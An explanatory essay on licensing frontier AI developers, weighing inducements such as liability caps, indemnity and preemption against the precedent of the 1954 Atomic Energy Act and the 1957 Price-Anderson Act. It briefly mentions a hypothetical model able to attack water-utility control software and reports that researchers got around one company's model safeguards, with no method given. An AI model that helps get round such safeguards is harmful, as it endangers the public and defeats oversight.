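# What governments could offer private AI developers in exchange for accepting licensing

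## What a licence is and why a government might have to offer something for it

A licence is a permission that the law requires before an activity may begin or continue. The authority that issues it can attach conditions, and can suspend or revoke it. Banks and nuclear reactor operators need licences in most countries, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each train a model and offer it to the American public without asking any authority for permission. The laws that single out such companies each set their own threshold for which ones they cover, based on computing power, revenue or spending.

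Several members of Congress want to require AI developers to get a licence, and most of them would impose the requirement without offering anything in return. Congress took a different approach in 1954, when it opened atomic energy to private firms that accepted licences, and the firms got something for accepting. An inducement of this kind is a benefit that a government gives a company only if it accepts a licence. The inducement an AI company would need depends on how much freedom it would lose under a licence. To judge that, one has to know how a licence differs from the milder measures often called regulation.

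### One release under different rules

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and plans to release it on 1 March. Its own tests show that a persistent user can get the model to find unknown flaws in the control software of water utilities and write working attacks on them. The company has added safeguards and thinks they are good enough, but some officials disagree.

If the law requires only registration, officials know that the model exists, who made it and perhaps how much computing power went into it. They can punish the company for failing to register, but they cannot stop the release.

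A duty to publish a safety plan gives the government something to hold the company to. If the plan rules out releasing a model with this ability and the company releases it anyway, the government may be able to fine the company. But the company wrote the plan. If the plan lets the company judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, a release on 1 March breaks no rule.

An outside audit would be very useful to officials because they could learn from it whether the safeguards work as the company claims, instead of taking the company's word for it. But an auditor only produces a report, and unless some other rule attaches a consequence to a bad one, the company can still release the model.

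In practice, a voluntary pledge may achieve more than any of these while it lasts. A company that has promised officials an early look at a model might well delay releasing it if they asked, but if the company refused, they could do nothing more.

Under a licensing system, a company cannot release a model unless the authority agrees. The authority can refuse, limit the release to vetted utilities and security firms, send inspectors, and withdraw permission if someone later gets round the safeguards. In the context of licensing, public control means holding these powers over a private company, whose shareholders still keep the profits and decide what to build next. Public ownership would go further. Officials would decide on releases as owners, they would also decide on salaries and the next model, and taxpayers would bear the losses.

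An emergency order also lets a government stop a model, and several proposals in Congress rely on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senate negotiators have also sought a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under a licensing system, a company can't release a model until the authority approves it, whereas under an emergency power it can release the model unless the government intervenes. A licence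 therefore requires the company to make the case for release, while an emergency power requires the government to learn of the danger and show that it is serious enough to justify an order.

### Who has asked for licensing, and why

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (PBS, 2023). Senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, liked the idea of a new agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another witness, IBM's Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency and would "potentially" require licences only in some cases, Axios (2023) reported.

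Altman's enthusiasm did not last. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, the subject was competition with China, and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the earlier proposal. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused him of "opposing all meaningful regulation".

Legislators have since taken up the demand. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to be tested by the Department of Energy and fine companies that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers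 would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and nobody could train or fine-tune one during the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

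Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal of 1 October 2026 looks most like a licence in the full sense. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the terms. Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Some conditions, such as a union representative on the board and a ban on owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, have little to do with dangerous models. Jayapal has published a framework but not yet a bill, and the framework does not define "AI company".

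The case for licensing is mostly about timing. Swenson (2026) writes in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, the announcement from Jayapal's office, that AI harms can spread too fast for enforcement after the fact, and that fines do not repair the damage. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, makes the argument more fully. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims, but money could not make good a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers themselves warn of, so the check has to come before the act. This seems right for catastrophes, but it is much less persuasive for lost wages or the unauthorised use of copyrighted books, which courts can put a price on and which Jayapal would police through the same charter.

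### The objections

Within days of Altman's testimony, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity called his proposal a "regulatory moat". The group's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* argues that licensing would load new competitors with compliance costs and help China close the gap. The first claim is hard to dispute as a tendency, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions in revenue and a start-up cannot. How much it matters depends on the threshold. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, as Baker Botts summarised it, would cover only companies that make very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Few newcomers are near that size, whereas Jayapal's charter would cover all newcomers.

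Anthropic's draft bill requires a court's consent before the government can halt a model, which suggests that at least one incumbent values its freedom to release models more than any protection a licence would give it from rivals. If licences mainly provided that protection, one would expect incumbents to keep asking for them instead.

Open models raise a different difficulty. Some developers publish their model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, so that anyone can download and run it. An authority can forbid further distribution, but it cannot recall the copies already on thousands of machines. The developer cannot shut those copies down either, so it could not meet a condition like Jayapal's emergency shutdown. A strict licence might therefore amount to a ban on open release, and much of the harm would fall on the researchers and small firms that depend on free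 models. Supporters of licensing can answer that someone should check a release beforehand precisely because nobody can undo it. That argument is strong for a handful of models above a high threshold but very weak for the many below it.

Congress could leave the checking to an agency, as it does with nuclear reactors. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's remark that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the technology. A fairer worry is whether an agency would know enough about AI, and the federal government's one attempt to make an AI company apply for a licence gives mixed evidence on that.

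### The law in December 2026

No federal statute requires a licence to train or release an AI model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause applies only to that section, so officials keep whatever powers they hold under other laws.

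Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. It counted access by any foreign person as an export, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The directive had put two commercial AI models under something close to a licence for eighteen days.

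Commerce's authority to do this was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had stated in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would grant the department the power it had just exercised. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Letters of this type usually restrict sales to particular buyers, often sales of chip-making equipment bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

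The episode reflects poorly on the government's expertise. According to press accounts, Commerce acted after another American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, and there was no published standard for settling the dispute. But the June order gives the National Security Agency a role in classified testing of models' cyber abilities, so a licensing authority would have some expertise to build on, at least in that field.

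The states have chosen the milder instruments, which the lawyer Tam lists in *United States*, a survey of the new rules. Since the start of 2026, large developers in California have had to make their safety frameworks public and tell the state about critical incidents, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York will impose similar duties from January 2027 through its RAISE Act. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. In the example above, the officials would have a plan to read, an incident report if something went wrong and, in Illinois, an auditor's findings, but none of the three laws would make the company wait for an answer before 1 March.

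The European Union has stronger powers, though they also stop short of a licence. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company whose general-purpose model passes a threshold, again 10²⁵ operations, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the serious risks and report serious incidents. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is close to revoking a licence. But it cannot make a company wait for approval before putting a model on sale.

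### Why offer anything?

A government does not normally pay people to obey the law, and Congress could simply enact a licence, but the obstacle in the United States for now is a lack of votes. The elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and 56 senators are too few to end a filibuster. Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, and Johnson hopes that any guardrails will be voluntary, like those in the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. A licence that the companies fight therefore has poor prospects before 2029. If they accepted or even requested one, it would have a better chance of passing, and they would have less reason to challenge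 it in court.

Much of the bargaining would concern who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose the model in the example causes $10 billion of damage. A liability cap legally limits what the company must pay, perhaps to $1 billion, and the victims bear the rest unless somebody else pays it. An indemnity is a promise by one party, here usually the government, to pay claims that would otherwise fall on another. A safe harbour protects the company from some legal claims if it has met stated conditions, such as keeping to the terms of its licence. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter, so the company would follow the federal rules and no longer those of California and New York as well.

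In 1954 the government controlled the nuclear fuel and classified information that firms needed to build a reactor. AI developers built their models themselves, and they can raise money on a scale that few governments would match. Anthropic, for example, was reportedly preparing a share offering of more than $100 billion in October 2026. It is therefore less clear what a government could offer these companies that they lack.

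## What firms gave and received under the 1954 Atomic Energy Act

Before 1954 an American company could not own a nuclear reactor or the fuel to run one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved both to the federal government under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the factories and laboratories of the wartime bomb project. The Commission also controlled access to nuclear information, through a new legal category of secrets called Restricted Data, and placed tight limits on patents. Mazuzan and Walker (1984) note in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation, that this monopoly was championed by some of the most conservative men in Congress, who had spent their careers fighting big government. The Cold War was beginning, and they wanted the United States to remain the only country with the bomb.

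Some companies worked within the government's monopoly early on because the Commission hired contractors to run its plants. Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Electric took over the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, in 1946, and in exchange the government agreed to provide an atomic laboratory near the company's headquarters in Schenectady, New York. General Electric owned no fuel and no reactor, but its engineers learned the trade at public expense, while companies that only sold electricity learned very little.

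From January 1951 the Commission let such companies in by giving their engineers security clearances to read secret reactor data. Each group of companies had to report back on whether its reactor idea was feasible. Four groups joined at the start: the chemical company Monsanto, Detroit Edison with Dow Chemical, Commonwealth Edison of Chicago, and the construction firm Bechtel with Pacific Gas and Electric. Most of the groups that took part studied a reactor that would make plutonium as well as electricity. Monsanto reasoned that atomic electricity would cost too much to compete, but that selling plutonium to the government could cover the loss. When Congress held hearings in the summer of 1953, a year before the new law, most witnesses said that private atomic power would need government help.

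President Eisenhower asked Congress in February 1954 to end the monopoly. Green (1973), in the law review article *Nuclear Power*, gives several reasons for the change. Britain and the Soviet Union had built nuclear weapons, so the secrets were plainly within other countries' reach. Government research had made civilian nuclear power look achievable, and utilities and manufacturers were pressing to invest. Some people also objected to keeping a basic industry of the future as an "island of socialism". Mazuzan and Walker put more weight on prestige. They say officials feared that countries short of energy would move closer to the Soviet Union if it developed civilian atomic power first.

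### Permission to own a reactor

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, kept it illegal to build or possess a reactor without a licence (section 101) but newly allowed the Commission to license private companies (sections 103 and 104). George Norris, a congressional lawyer who drafted much of the Act, took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934.

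Permission was probably the most valuable thing the government gave, and also the easiest to give, because the government only had to lift its own ban. It was not strictly an inducement to accept licensing, because a company had no option of building an unlicensed reactor. Its alternative was a coal or oil power station, which it already knew how to build, so any inducement to choose a reactor had to come on top of permission.

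Congress created two kinds of reactor licence. The Commission could issue a commercial licence under section 103 only after finding in writing that the type of reactor had "practical value for industrial or commercial purposes". The Commission and its overseers in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, took this to mean that the reactor could compete with other sources of energy, and in the 1950s no reactor could. Power companies therefore got research licences under section 104, which covered reactors meant to demonstrate practical value. On paper the research licence was a much better deal:

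| | Commercial licence (section 103) | Research licence (section 104) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Whatever conditions the Commission sets to carry out the Act | The "minimum amount" that still protects security, health and safety |
| Charge for using government fuel | Compulsory | Optional |
| Further charge for fuel consumed | Compulsory | Not required |
| Longest term | 40 years, renewable | No limit in the Act |
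| Attorney General's advice on competition before issue | Required, with exceptions | Not required |

The promise of minimum regulation affected the rules the Commission wrote. An early draft of the fuel rules required companies to keep double-entry accounts, measure every shipment and follow detailed instructions for guarding the material. The commissioners thought this too exacting, so Harold Price, who ran the licensing work, wrote a version that left out nearly all of it. He argued that a company could keep its records "on the back of an envelope" as long as inspectors could see them. He reasoned that companies would take care of the fuel because it was worth more than gold and they would have to pay for any they lost.

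Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, objected that an enemy might quietly collect enough material for a weapon, but the rule went through anyway. Strauss's argument seems to have been the stronger one. A company that has to pay for lost fuel will spend up to the price of the fuel on guarding it, but the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb would do far more harm than that price covers, and the harm would fall on other people.

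Companies could also start building before they had answered every safety question. The Commission would issue a conditional construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build the plant without undue risk and would supply the missing information later. In early 1956 its general manager, Kenneth Fields, expected it to issue such permits for all the early power reactors. Under Section 185, if the company then built the plant as described and nobody showed good cause against granting the licence, the Commission had to issue it. A company would hardly have spent several years investing in a plant without some commitment of this kind.

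### Fuel that stayed government property

Under section 52 the government kept title to all special nuclear material, the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium, including any plutonium produced in a private reactor. The Commission had argued against this because it thought it impractical to let companies own reactors but not the fuel inside them, and industry generally agreed. The Joint Committee insisted because it believed Congress would never pass a bill that let private companies own enough material for a weapon. The government's strongest hold over reactor owners therefore came from a fear of bombs, and nobody seems to have designed it as a way to control electricity companies.

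Section 53 let the Commission lend the fuel to companies. A company applied for fuel and its reactor licence at the same time, and the Commission allocated enough fuel for the whole licence period. The company paid a charge for using the fuel, unless the Commission waived it, and could use the fuel only as the licence allowed. Section 161m let the Commission process the used fuel in its own plants. It had to charge non-discriminatory prices that reasonably compensated the government. If the reactor had made plutonium, the Commission paid the company a "fair price" for producing it, and section 56 let the Commission guarantee that price for up to seven years. Monsanto had hoped in 1950 that plutonium would help pay for electricity, and the Act now provided for this.

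Lending the fuel gave the Commission a power that few regulators have. If it revoked a licence, section 186 let it take back the fuel immediately, so the company could not keep running its reactor and force the Commission to go to court to stop it. Normally the company would get a hearing before it lost its licence. In cases of "extreme importance" to defence or public safety, though, the Commission could remove the fuel before any hearing, or enter the plant and run it, paying for the use of the plant afterwards.

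The government's ownership of the fuel also helped to justify regulation. Congress opened the Act with findings about why the government should control the industry, and the reason in section 2b is that companies would be using "the property of the United States". A lender can attach conditions to a loan, so on this reasoning a reactor owner had weaker grounds for objecting to safety rules than a factory owner who used only his own property.

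In other findings in section 2, Congress cited the effects of nuclear materials on interstate commerce and the possibility that an accident in one state would cause damage in another. Those reasons would have supported regulation even if the companies had owned their fuel, and similar reasons can still be used to support regulating AI.

Companies saw drawbacks as well as benefits in borrowing fuel from the government. Alfred Iddles, the president of the equipment maker Babcock and Wilcox, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that government ownership of the fuel would make private investment less attractive. Green lists dependence on the Commission for fuel and services among the reasons industry's early enthusiasm cooled so quickly. The loans were valuable only because Congress had prohibited private sales of the fuel, and a company that accepted one had to worry about what the government, as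 the only supplier, might do next.

### Secrets and patents

A company also needed to know how to design a reactor, and much of that knowledge was secret by law. Section 11 defined Restricted Data to include information on the design of bombs and on the use of nuclear material "in the production of energy". The workings of a power station were therefore secret until the Commission declassified them. Section 142 required the Commission to keep Restricted Data under review and to release whatever it could publish without undue risk.

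Companies could apply for an access permit, which let their staff see the Restricted Data they needed for civilian work. The Commission had given a few groups such access as a favour in 1951, and the permits made it a regular procedure. From 1956 the public could see the applications and permits in a reading room in Washington, but not the data itself.

In return for access, companies agreed, among other things, to let the government vet their staff. Section 145 required anyone seeking a reactor licence to agree in writing to keep each employee away from Restricted Data until the government had investigated the employee's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had approved. This gave federal officials a say in which engineers private companies could assign to their reactor projects.

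Access to reactor data seems to have produced applicants. Detroit Edison and Commonwealth Edison, both members of the first study groups of 1951, led two of the first four proposals when the Commission invited companies to build demonstration reactors in 1955. It is hard to see how either could have proposed a reactor without having read the data, though they may also have been the most interested companies from the start. Letting them read the data cost the government very little compared with building a reactor for them.

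Patents caused more trouble, because Congress wanted to reward inventors without letting the Commission's old contractors dominate the industry. The 1954 Act removed the special patent restrictions of 1946, except for inventions useful only in weapons, so a company could patent an improvement to a reactor and charge others to use it. But Eisenhower and Strauss feared that a few contractors would use their head start to shut everyone else out, and they asked for a period of compulsory licensing.

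Under Section 153, the Commission could require the owner of a patent of primary importance to atomic energy to license it to another company for a reasonable royalty, if the owner had applied for the patent before September 1959. The other company had to show that it needed the invention and could not get it on reasonable terms. Anything a company invented under a Commission contract belonged to the Commission, unless the Commission waived its claim. These rules helped newcomers by giving them access to their rivals' inventions. For an established contractor, they were closer to a condition it accepted in order to do business.

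### What the companies accepted

To get a licence, a company first had to satisfy the Commission that its reactor was safe. It submitted a report describing the worst accident it could imagine and explaining how the design would prevent it or limit the damage. The Commission's staff and a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, then reviewed the report. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired an earlier version of this committee, recalled that its members would try to think of a plausible accident worse than any in the report, and judged the company's analysis inadequate if they succeeded. Ordinary industries had learned safety by trial and error, but Teller thought that a single error with a reactor could endanger a whole city.

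The company also had to accept later changes to the rules. Section 187 made every licence subject to changes in the Commission's regulations, and section 183 made it subject to changes in the Act. The government could therefore change the terms of a licence without the company's consent. The company's protection was mostly procedural. If the Commission proposed to amend or revoke its licence, the company could demand a hearing under section 189 and challenge the result in court.

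A commercial licensee also had to agree to give the Commission technical data about its work, which the Commission could use only for security, health and safety purposes. That limit mattered to companies that did not want their methods to reach competitors. Section 161p let the Commission require reports and records and send inspectors. Section 107 required individual licences for the people who operated the controls. Strauss had asked Congress to leave out this requirement and make each company responsible for its own operators, but Carl Hinshaw, a congressman from California, replied that the work could be dangerous and that the Commission should examine the operators itself.

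Some conditions covered ownership and competition. The Commission could not license a company that it had reason to believe was "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners. A licensee could not transfer the licence, or control of it, without the Commission's written consent. Under section 105, the antitrust laws still applied, and the Commission could revoke a licence if a court found that the licensee had broken them in its atomic business. For a commercial licence, the Attorney General also had up to 90 days to advise whether issuing it would conflict with those laws, and the government had to publish the advice. Commercial licences were also non-exclusive, so the Act offered companies little protection from competitors.

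Section 108 gave the government its largest power. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend any licence, take back the fuel, or order a plant to run and send in its own people to run it. The company would receive "just compensation" for damage caused by removing the fuel or operating the plant. If the company thought the Commission's offer was too low, it could collect 75% of the offer at once under section 171 and sue for the rest. But section 108 provided no compensation for suspending a licence, so if the Commission had ordered a plant to stand idle and left the fuel where it was, the owner would apparently have borne the loss.

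Some companies disliked these heavy conditions, but others cared more about knowing what was allowed. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee that atomic energy would inevitably be among the most heavily regulated American industries. He asked for clear rules so that companies and the Commission could avoid disputes over them. General Electric had worked for the Commission for eight years by then and was used to its supervision, so McCune may have found heavy regulation easier to accept than an electricity company would.

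### Subsidies under a clause headed "No Subsidy"

Section 169 of the Act, headed "No Subsidy", barred the Commission from spending its funds on building or operating a licensed reactor, except under a contract or other arrangement made under section 31. Section 31 directed the Commission to support research, including "the demonstration of the practical value" of reactors for industrial or commercial purposes. Section 104 used nearly the same words to describe the reactors that could get research licences. Almost any early power reactor was therefore the kind of project the Commission could fund as research.

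The Commission used the exception within months. In January 1955 it announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which invited companies to propose reactors. The Commission offered to waive for seven years the charge for using government fuel, to do some agreed research in its own laboratories for free, and to pay the company a fixed sum for other research on the design. The waiver depended on the two-licence system, because the Commission had no power to waive the fuel charge for a commercial licensee.

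The fixed sum limited what the public could lose. If the Commission had agreed to pay $4 million for research on a new reactor and the research had cost $7 million, the company would have had to pay the other $3 million, as well as any overrun in building the plant. In return for its money, the Commission got the research results, which it could share with every interested company. That made the subsidy easier to defend, since one firm's grant could help the whole industry, but it also meant that the firm was partly working for its competitors.

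The contract with the Yankee Atomic Electric Company is the clearest example. In 1955 Yankee proposed a 175-megawatt reactor at Rowe, Massachusetts, designed by Westinghouse. The Commission would help with research and waive the fuel charge, and the company would pay to build the plant. The two sides disagreed about what research the Commission should do, and they did not sign until June 1956. Construction then stayed close to schedule, and the plant began operating in 1960.

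Small utilities complained that they could not afford these terms. The Commission responded in September 1955 by announcing a second round, for reactors of 5 to 40 megawatts, in which it would pay for and own the reactor. It had already made a deal of this type at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, where it owned a 60-megawatt reactor and the Duquesne Light Company owned the turbine and bought the steam.

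Mazuzan and Walker explain that government ownership avoided a conflict with section 169's ban on subsidising construction. The ban applied only to licensed reactors, and section 110 exempted reactors that contractors built or ran on the Commission's account from licensing. The most generous help therefore went to projects in which the government was an owner as well as a regulator. In January 1957 the Commission announced a third round for private utilities with more advanced designs, returning to terms like those of the first.

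### How companies responded

Green describes a rush of business interest after the Act passed, which soon faded when companies looked at the economics. Mazuzan and Walker instead find little immediate interest in building reactors, and say this was largely why the Commission started its subsidy programme. These accounts can both be right, because it cost a company little to study the technology, send someone to a conference or announce an interest in atomic power, but a reactor would tie up a great deal of money for years.

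The subsidies drew a modest response, with four proposals in the first round. Commonwealth Edison's group withdrew its request for help in August 1955 and built its reactor at Dresden, Illinois, without the research subsidy. The Consumers Public Power District of Nebraska could not carry the financial risk, and the Commission eventually agreed to own the district's reactor. Detroit Edison's group signed a contract in 1956 for a fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it consumed, but a legal and political dispute long delayed the project. Only Yankee's project went smoothly. The second round attracted seven proposals. The Commission's selection board found four acceptable, but only two led to finished agreements, for small reactors at Elk River, Minnesota, and Piqua, Ohio.

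Consolidated Edison of New York did not want the subsidy. Its managers disliked government intrusion and thought that private enterprise should pay for commercial atomic power. In May 1956 the company got a permit to build a reactor at Indian Point, on the Hudson River, without joining the programme. It still needed the licence and the government's fuel, and it had to accept the same safety review as everyone else. The government's control therefore cannot have depended on the subsidy.

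General Electric moved fastest, and in August 1957 it received the first operating licence for a privately owned reactor, an experimental plant at Vallecitos in California, fourteen months after construction began. It had drawn heavily on boiling-water reactor research at Argonne, one of the Commission's laboratories. Such research helped companies but never appeared in a subsidy contract. In early 1954, before the Act passed, Strauss had announced a plan to build five experimental reactors of different types within five years, and companies could learn from all of them. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, concludes that the right to own reactors, liberal licensing and better access to technical data provided the essential conditions for private nuclear power. That seems fair, but the slow response suggests these conditions were not sufficient.

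Cost was the main obstacle. Early atomic power stations were certain to cost more to build and run than coal or oil stations, and an American Management Association symposium concluded in 1957 that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for another decade. Strauss's prediction of electricity "too cheap to meter" was about the distant future, and he knew that the cost was deterring companies. The companies that went ahead were mostly large ones that could afford to wait, or smaller ones for which the government paid much of the cost.

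The other obstacle was the risk of an accident so large that the claims would bankrupt the company. The 1954 Act contained no indemnity for reactor owners, and Congress did not add one until September 1957, after the permission, the fuel loans, the access permits and the research money were in place. The only indemnity in the original Act protected the government. Section 53 required everyone who borrowed nuclear fuel to agree to hold the United States "harmless from any damages" that resulted from its use.

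## Accident indemnity for reactor owners under the 1957 Price-Anderson Act

The government bore the risk of an accident while it owned all the reactors, but private owners would have to pay the victims from their own assets. Francis McCune of General Electric raised the problem with the Joint Committee in 1954, calling it "bigger than any that business has ever had to face" and saying that the damage could exceed all the assets of a contractor or an insurance company. He wanted companies to buy whatever insurance they could and the government to cover the rest. Congress left this out of the 1954 Act because it had not studied the question and no private reactor would run for years.

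### What insurers would sell

Insurers normally set their prices from past losses, but reactors had almost no record of accidents. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission cleared ten insurance executives to read its files and visit its plants. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than any known in industry. No single insurer could carry such a risk, so insurers formed three pools to which each member contributed. By May 1956 the pools could together offer $60 million to $65 million for each site. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million, according to Mazuzan and Walker.

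The power companies told Congress that this was not enough. Willis Gale, the chairman of Commonwealth Edison, argued in early 1956 that cheap atomic power would benefit everybody, and asked "why not have the risk shared by all the people through the Federal Government?" Philip Sporn of American Gas and Electric said that only working reactors could show how likely an accident was, but that companies could not finish and run reactors without some assurance that there would be money to pay the claims.

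In 1955 Hudson Searing of Consolidated Edison said that the lack of insurance would not hold up his company's plans. In March 1956 he told a closed seminar of the Joint Committee that the company would build its reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the problem. A year later McCune said that General Electric would stop work on Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant if Congress failed to act. He added that all of General Electric's civilian reactor contracts allowed work to stop if liability protection was unavailable.

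Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman on the Joint Committee, complained that companies which had campaigned for private atomic power were now "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for an incentive. In January 1956 the McKinney Panel, an outside group advising the committee, thought that companies could continue for at least two or three years before insurance became an obstacle, and that a federal programme should be a last resort.

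### How the scheme worked

The Price-Anderson Act is named after its sponsors, Representative Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson, who had himself worked in insurance. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957.

To hold a licence, the owner of a large reactor had to carry as much liability insurance as the private market would sell, which was $60 million. The owner also signed an agreement in which the government promised to pay up to $500 million of claims above the insurance. In return, the owner paid a yearly fee of $30 for every thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor could produce.

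The act capped liability at $560 million, the sum of the two amounts. If claims exceeded the cap, a court could divide the money among the victims, and Congress could consider voting extra funds, but nobody had a legal duty to pay the rest. The table shows who would have paid for accidents of different sizes.

| Damage to the public | Private insurers pay | Government pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
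| $40 million | $40 million | nothing | nothing |
| $300 million | $60 million | $240 million | nothing |
| $900 million | $60 million | $500 million | $340 million |
| $7 billion | $60 million | $500 million | $6.44 billion |

The protection covered the reactor's owner and the companies that designed and built the reactor or supplied its parts. This mattered a great deal to General Electric and Westinghouse. If a small utility had gone bankrupt after an accident, the victims would have looked for somebody richer to sue, most obviously the manufacturers.

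James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. The figure did not come from any study of accidents. Anderson liked it because he thought members worried about the budget would reject an unlimited commitment. The Commission had asked for an unlimited indemnity, arguing that nobody could say how large the worst accident might be, but accepted the limit because it wanted a bill to pass.

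Congress also used the indemnity to change how the Commission issued licences. The first version of the bill failed in 1956 in a dispute over whether the government should build more reactors itself. Around the same time, the Commission approved the fast breeder reactor proposed by Detroit Edison's group, despite doubts among its own safety advisers, and then resisted publishing their report. When Congress reconsidered the bill in 1957, Anderson added three requirements. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, now a permanent body under the Act, had to review every application for a power reactor. The Commission had to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on every application.

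The Commission's staff expected these changes to cause delay, and the commissioners accepted them only because they wanted the indemnity so much. McCune endorsed the changes. A company about to receive $500 million of protection had little reason to fight over a public hearing, so the industry accepted tighter licensing that it might otherwise have resisted.

### The cap and the worst case

In May 1956 Willard Libby, a chemist and commissioner, gave the Joint Committee estimates of accident damage that went as high as $200 million. Anderson took this to mean that $560 million would be ample. A month later the Commission sent corrected figures. A complete release of radioactive material from a plant generating 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, the size of Dresden, could cause up to $900 million of property damage. The Joint Committee kept the cap at $560 million.

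Anderson had also asked for a fuller study, which the Commission assigned to Brookhaven National Laboratory, one of its research centres. The study, WASH-740, reached Congress in March 1957. WASH-740 considered a hypothetical reactor of 100,000 to 200,000 kilowatts, about thirty miles from a large city, that had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of radioactive material. It analysed three accidents of increasing severity under different weather conditions.

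In the mildest case the containment building held and probably nobody was hurt. In the worst, half of the radioactive material escaped. Depending mainly on the weather, this accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion of damage to property. Against the upper figure, the cap would have covered 8% of the loss:

$560 million ÷ $7,000 million = 0.08

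A family with a $10,000 house in the contaminated area would have received about $800, or less in practice, because the $7 billion damage estimate left out claims for injuries and deaths, which the same fund would have had to cover. The researchers also warned that a worse combination of conditions could cause more damage, and they declined to name a maximum. This supported the Commission's original request for an unlimited indemnity, which the Commission had already dropped.

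The study described such an accident as extremely unlikely. The few experts who would give odds put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The study said these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

Holifield, the only member of the Joint Committee to vote against the 1957 bill, used WASH-740 to argue that supporters of the indemnity were presenting a large subsidy as protection for the public. He wanted reactors built at isolated sites until people knew more about them. The House was so indifferent that it struggled to keep enough members in the chamber, and it passed the bill on a voice vote.

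### How the industry took over the government's share

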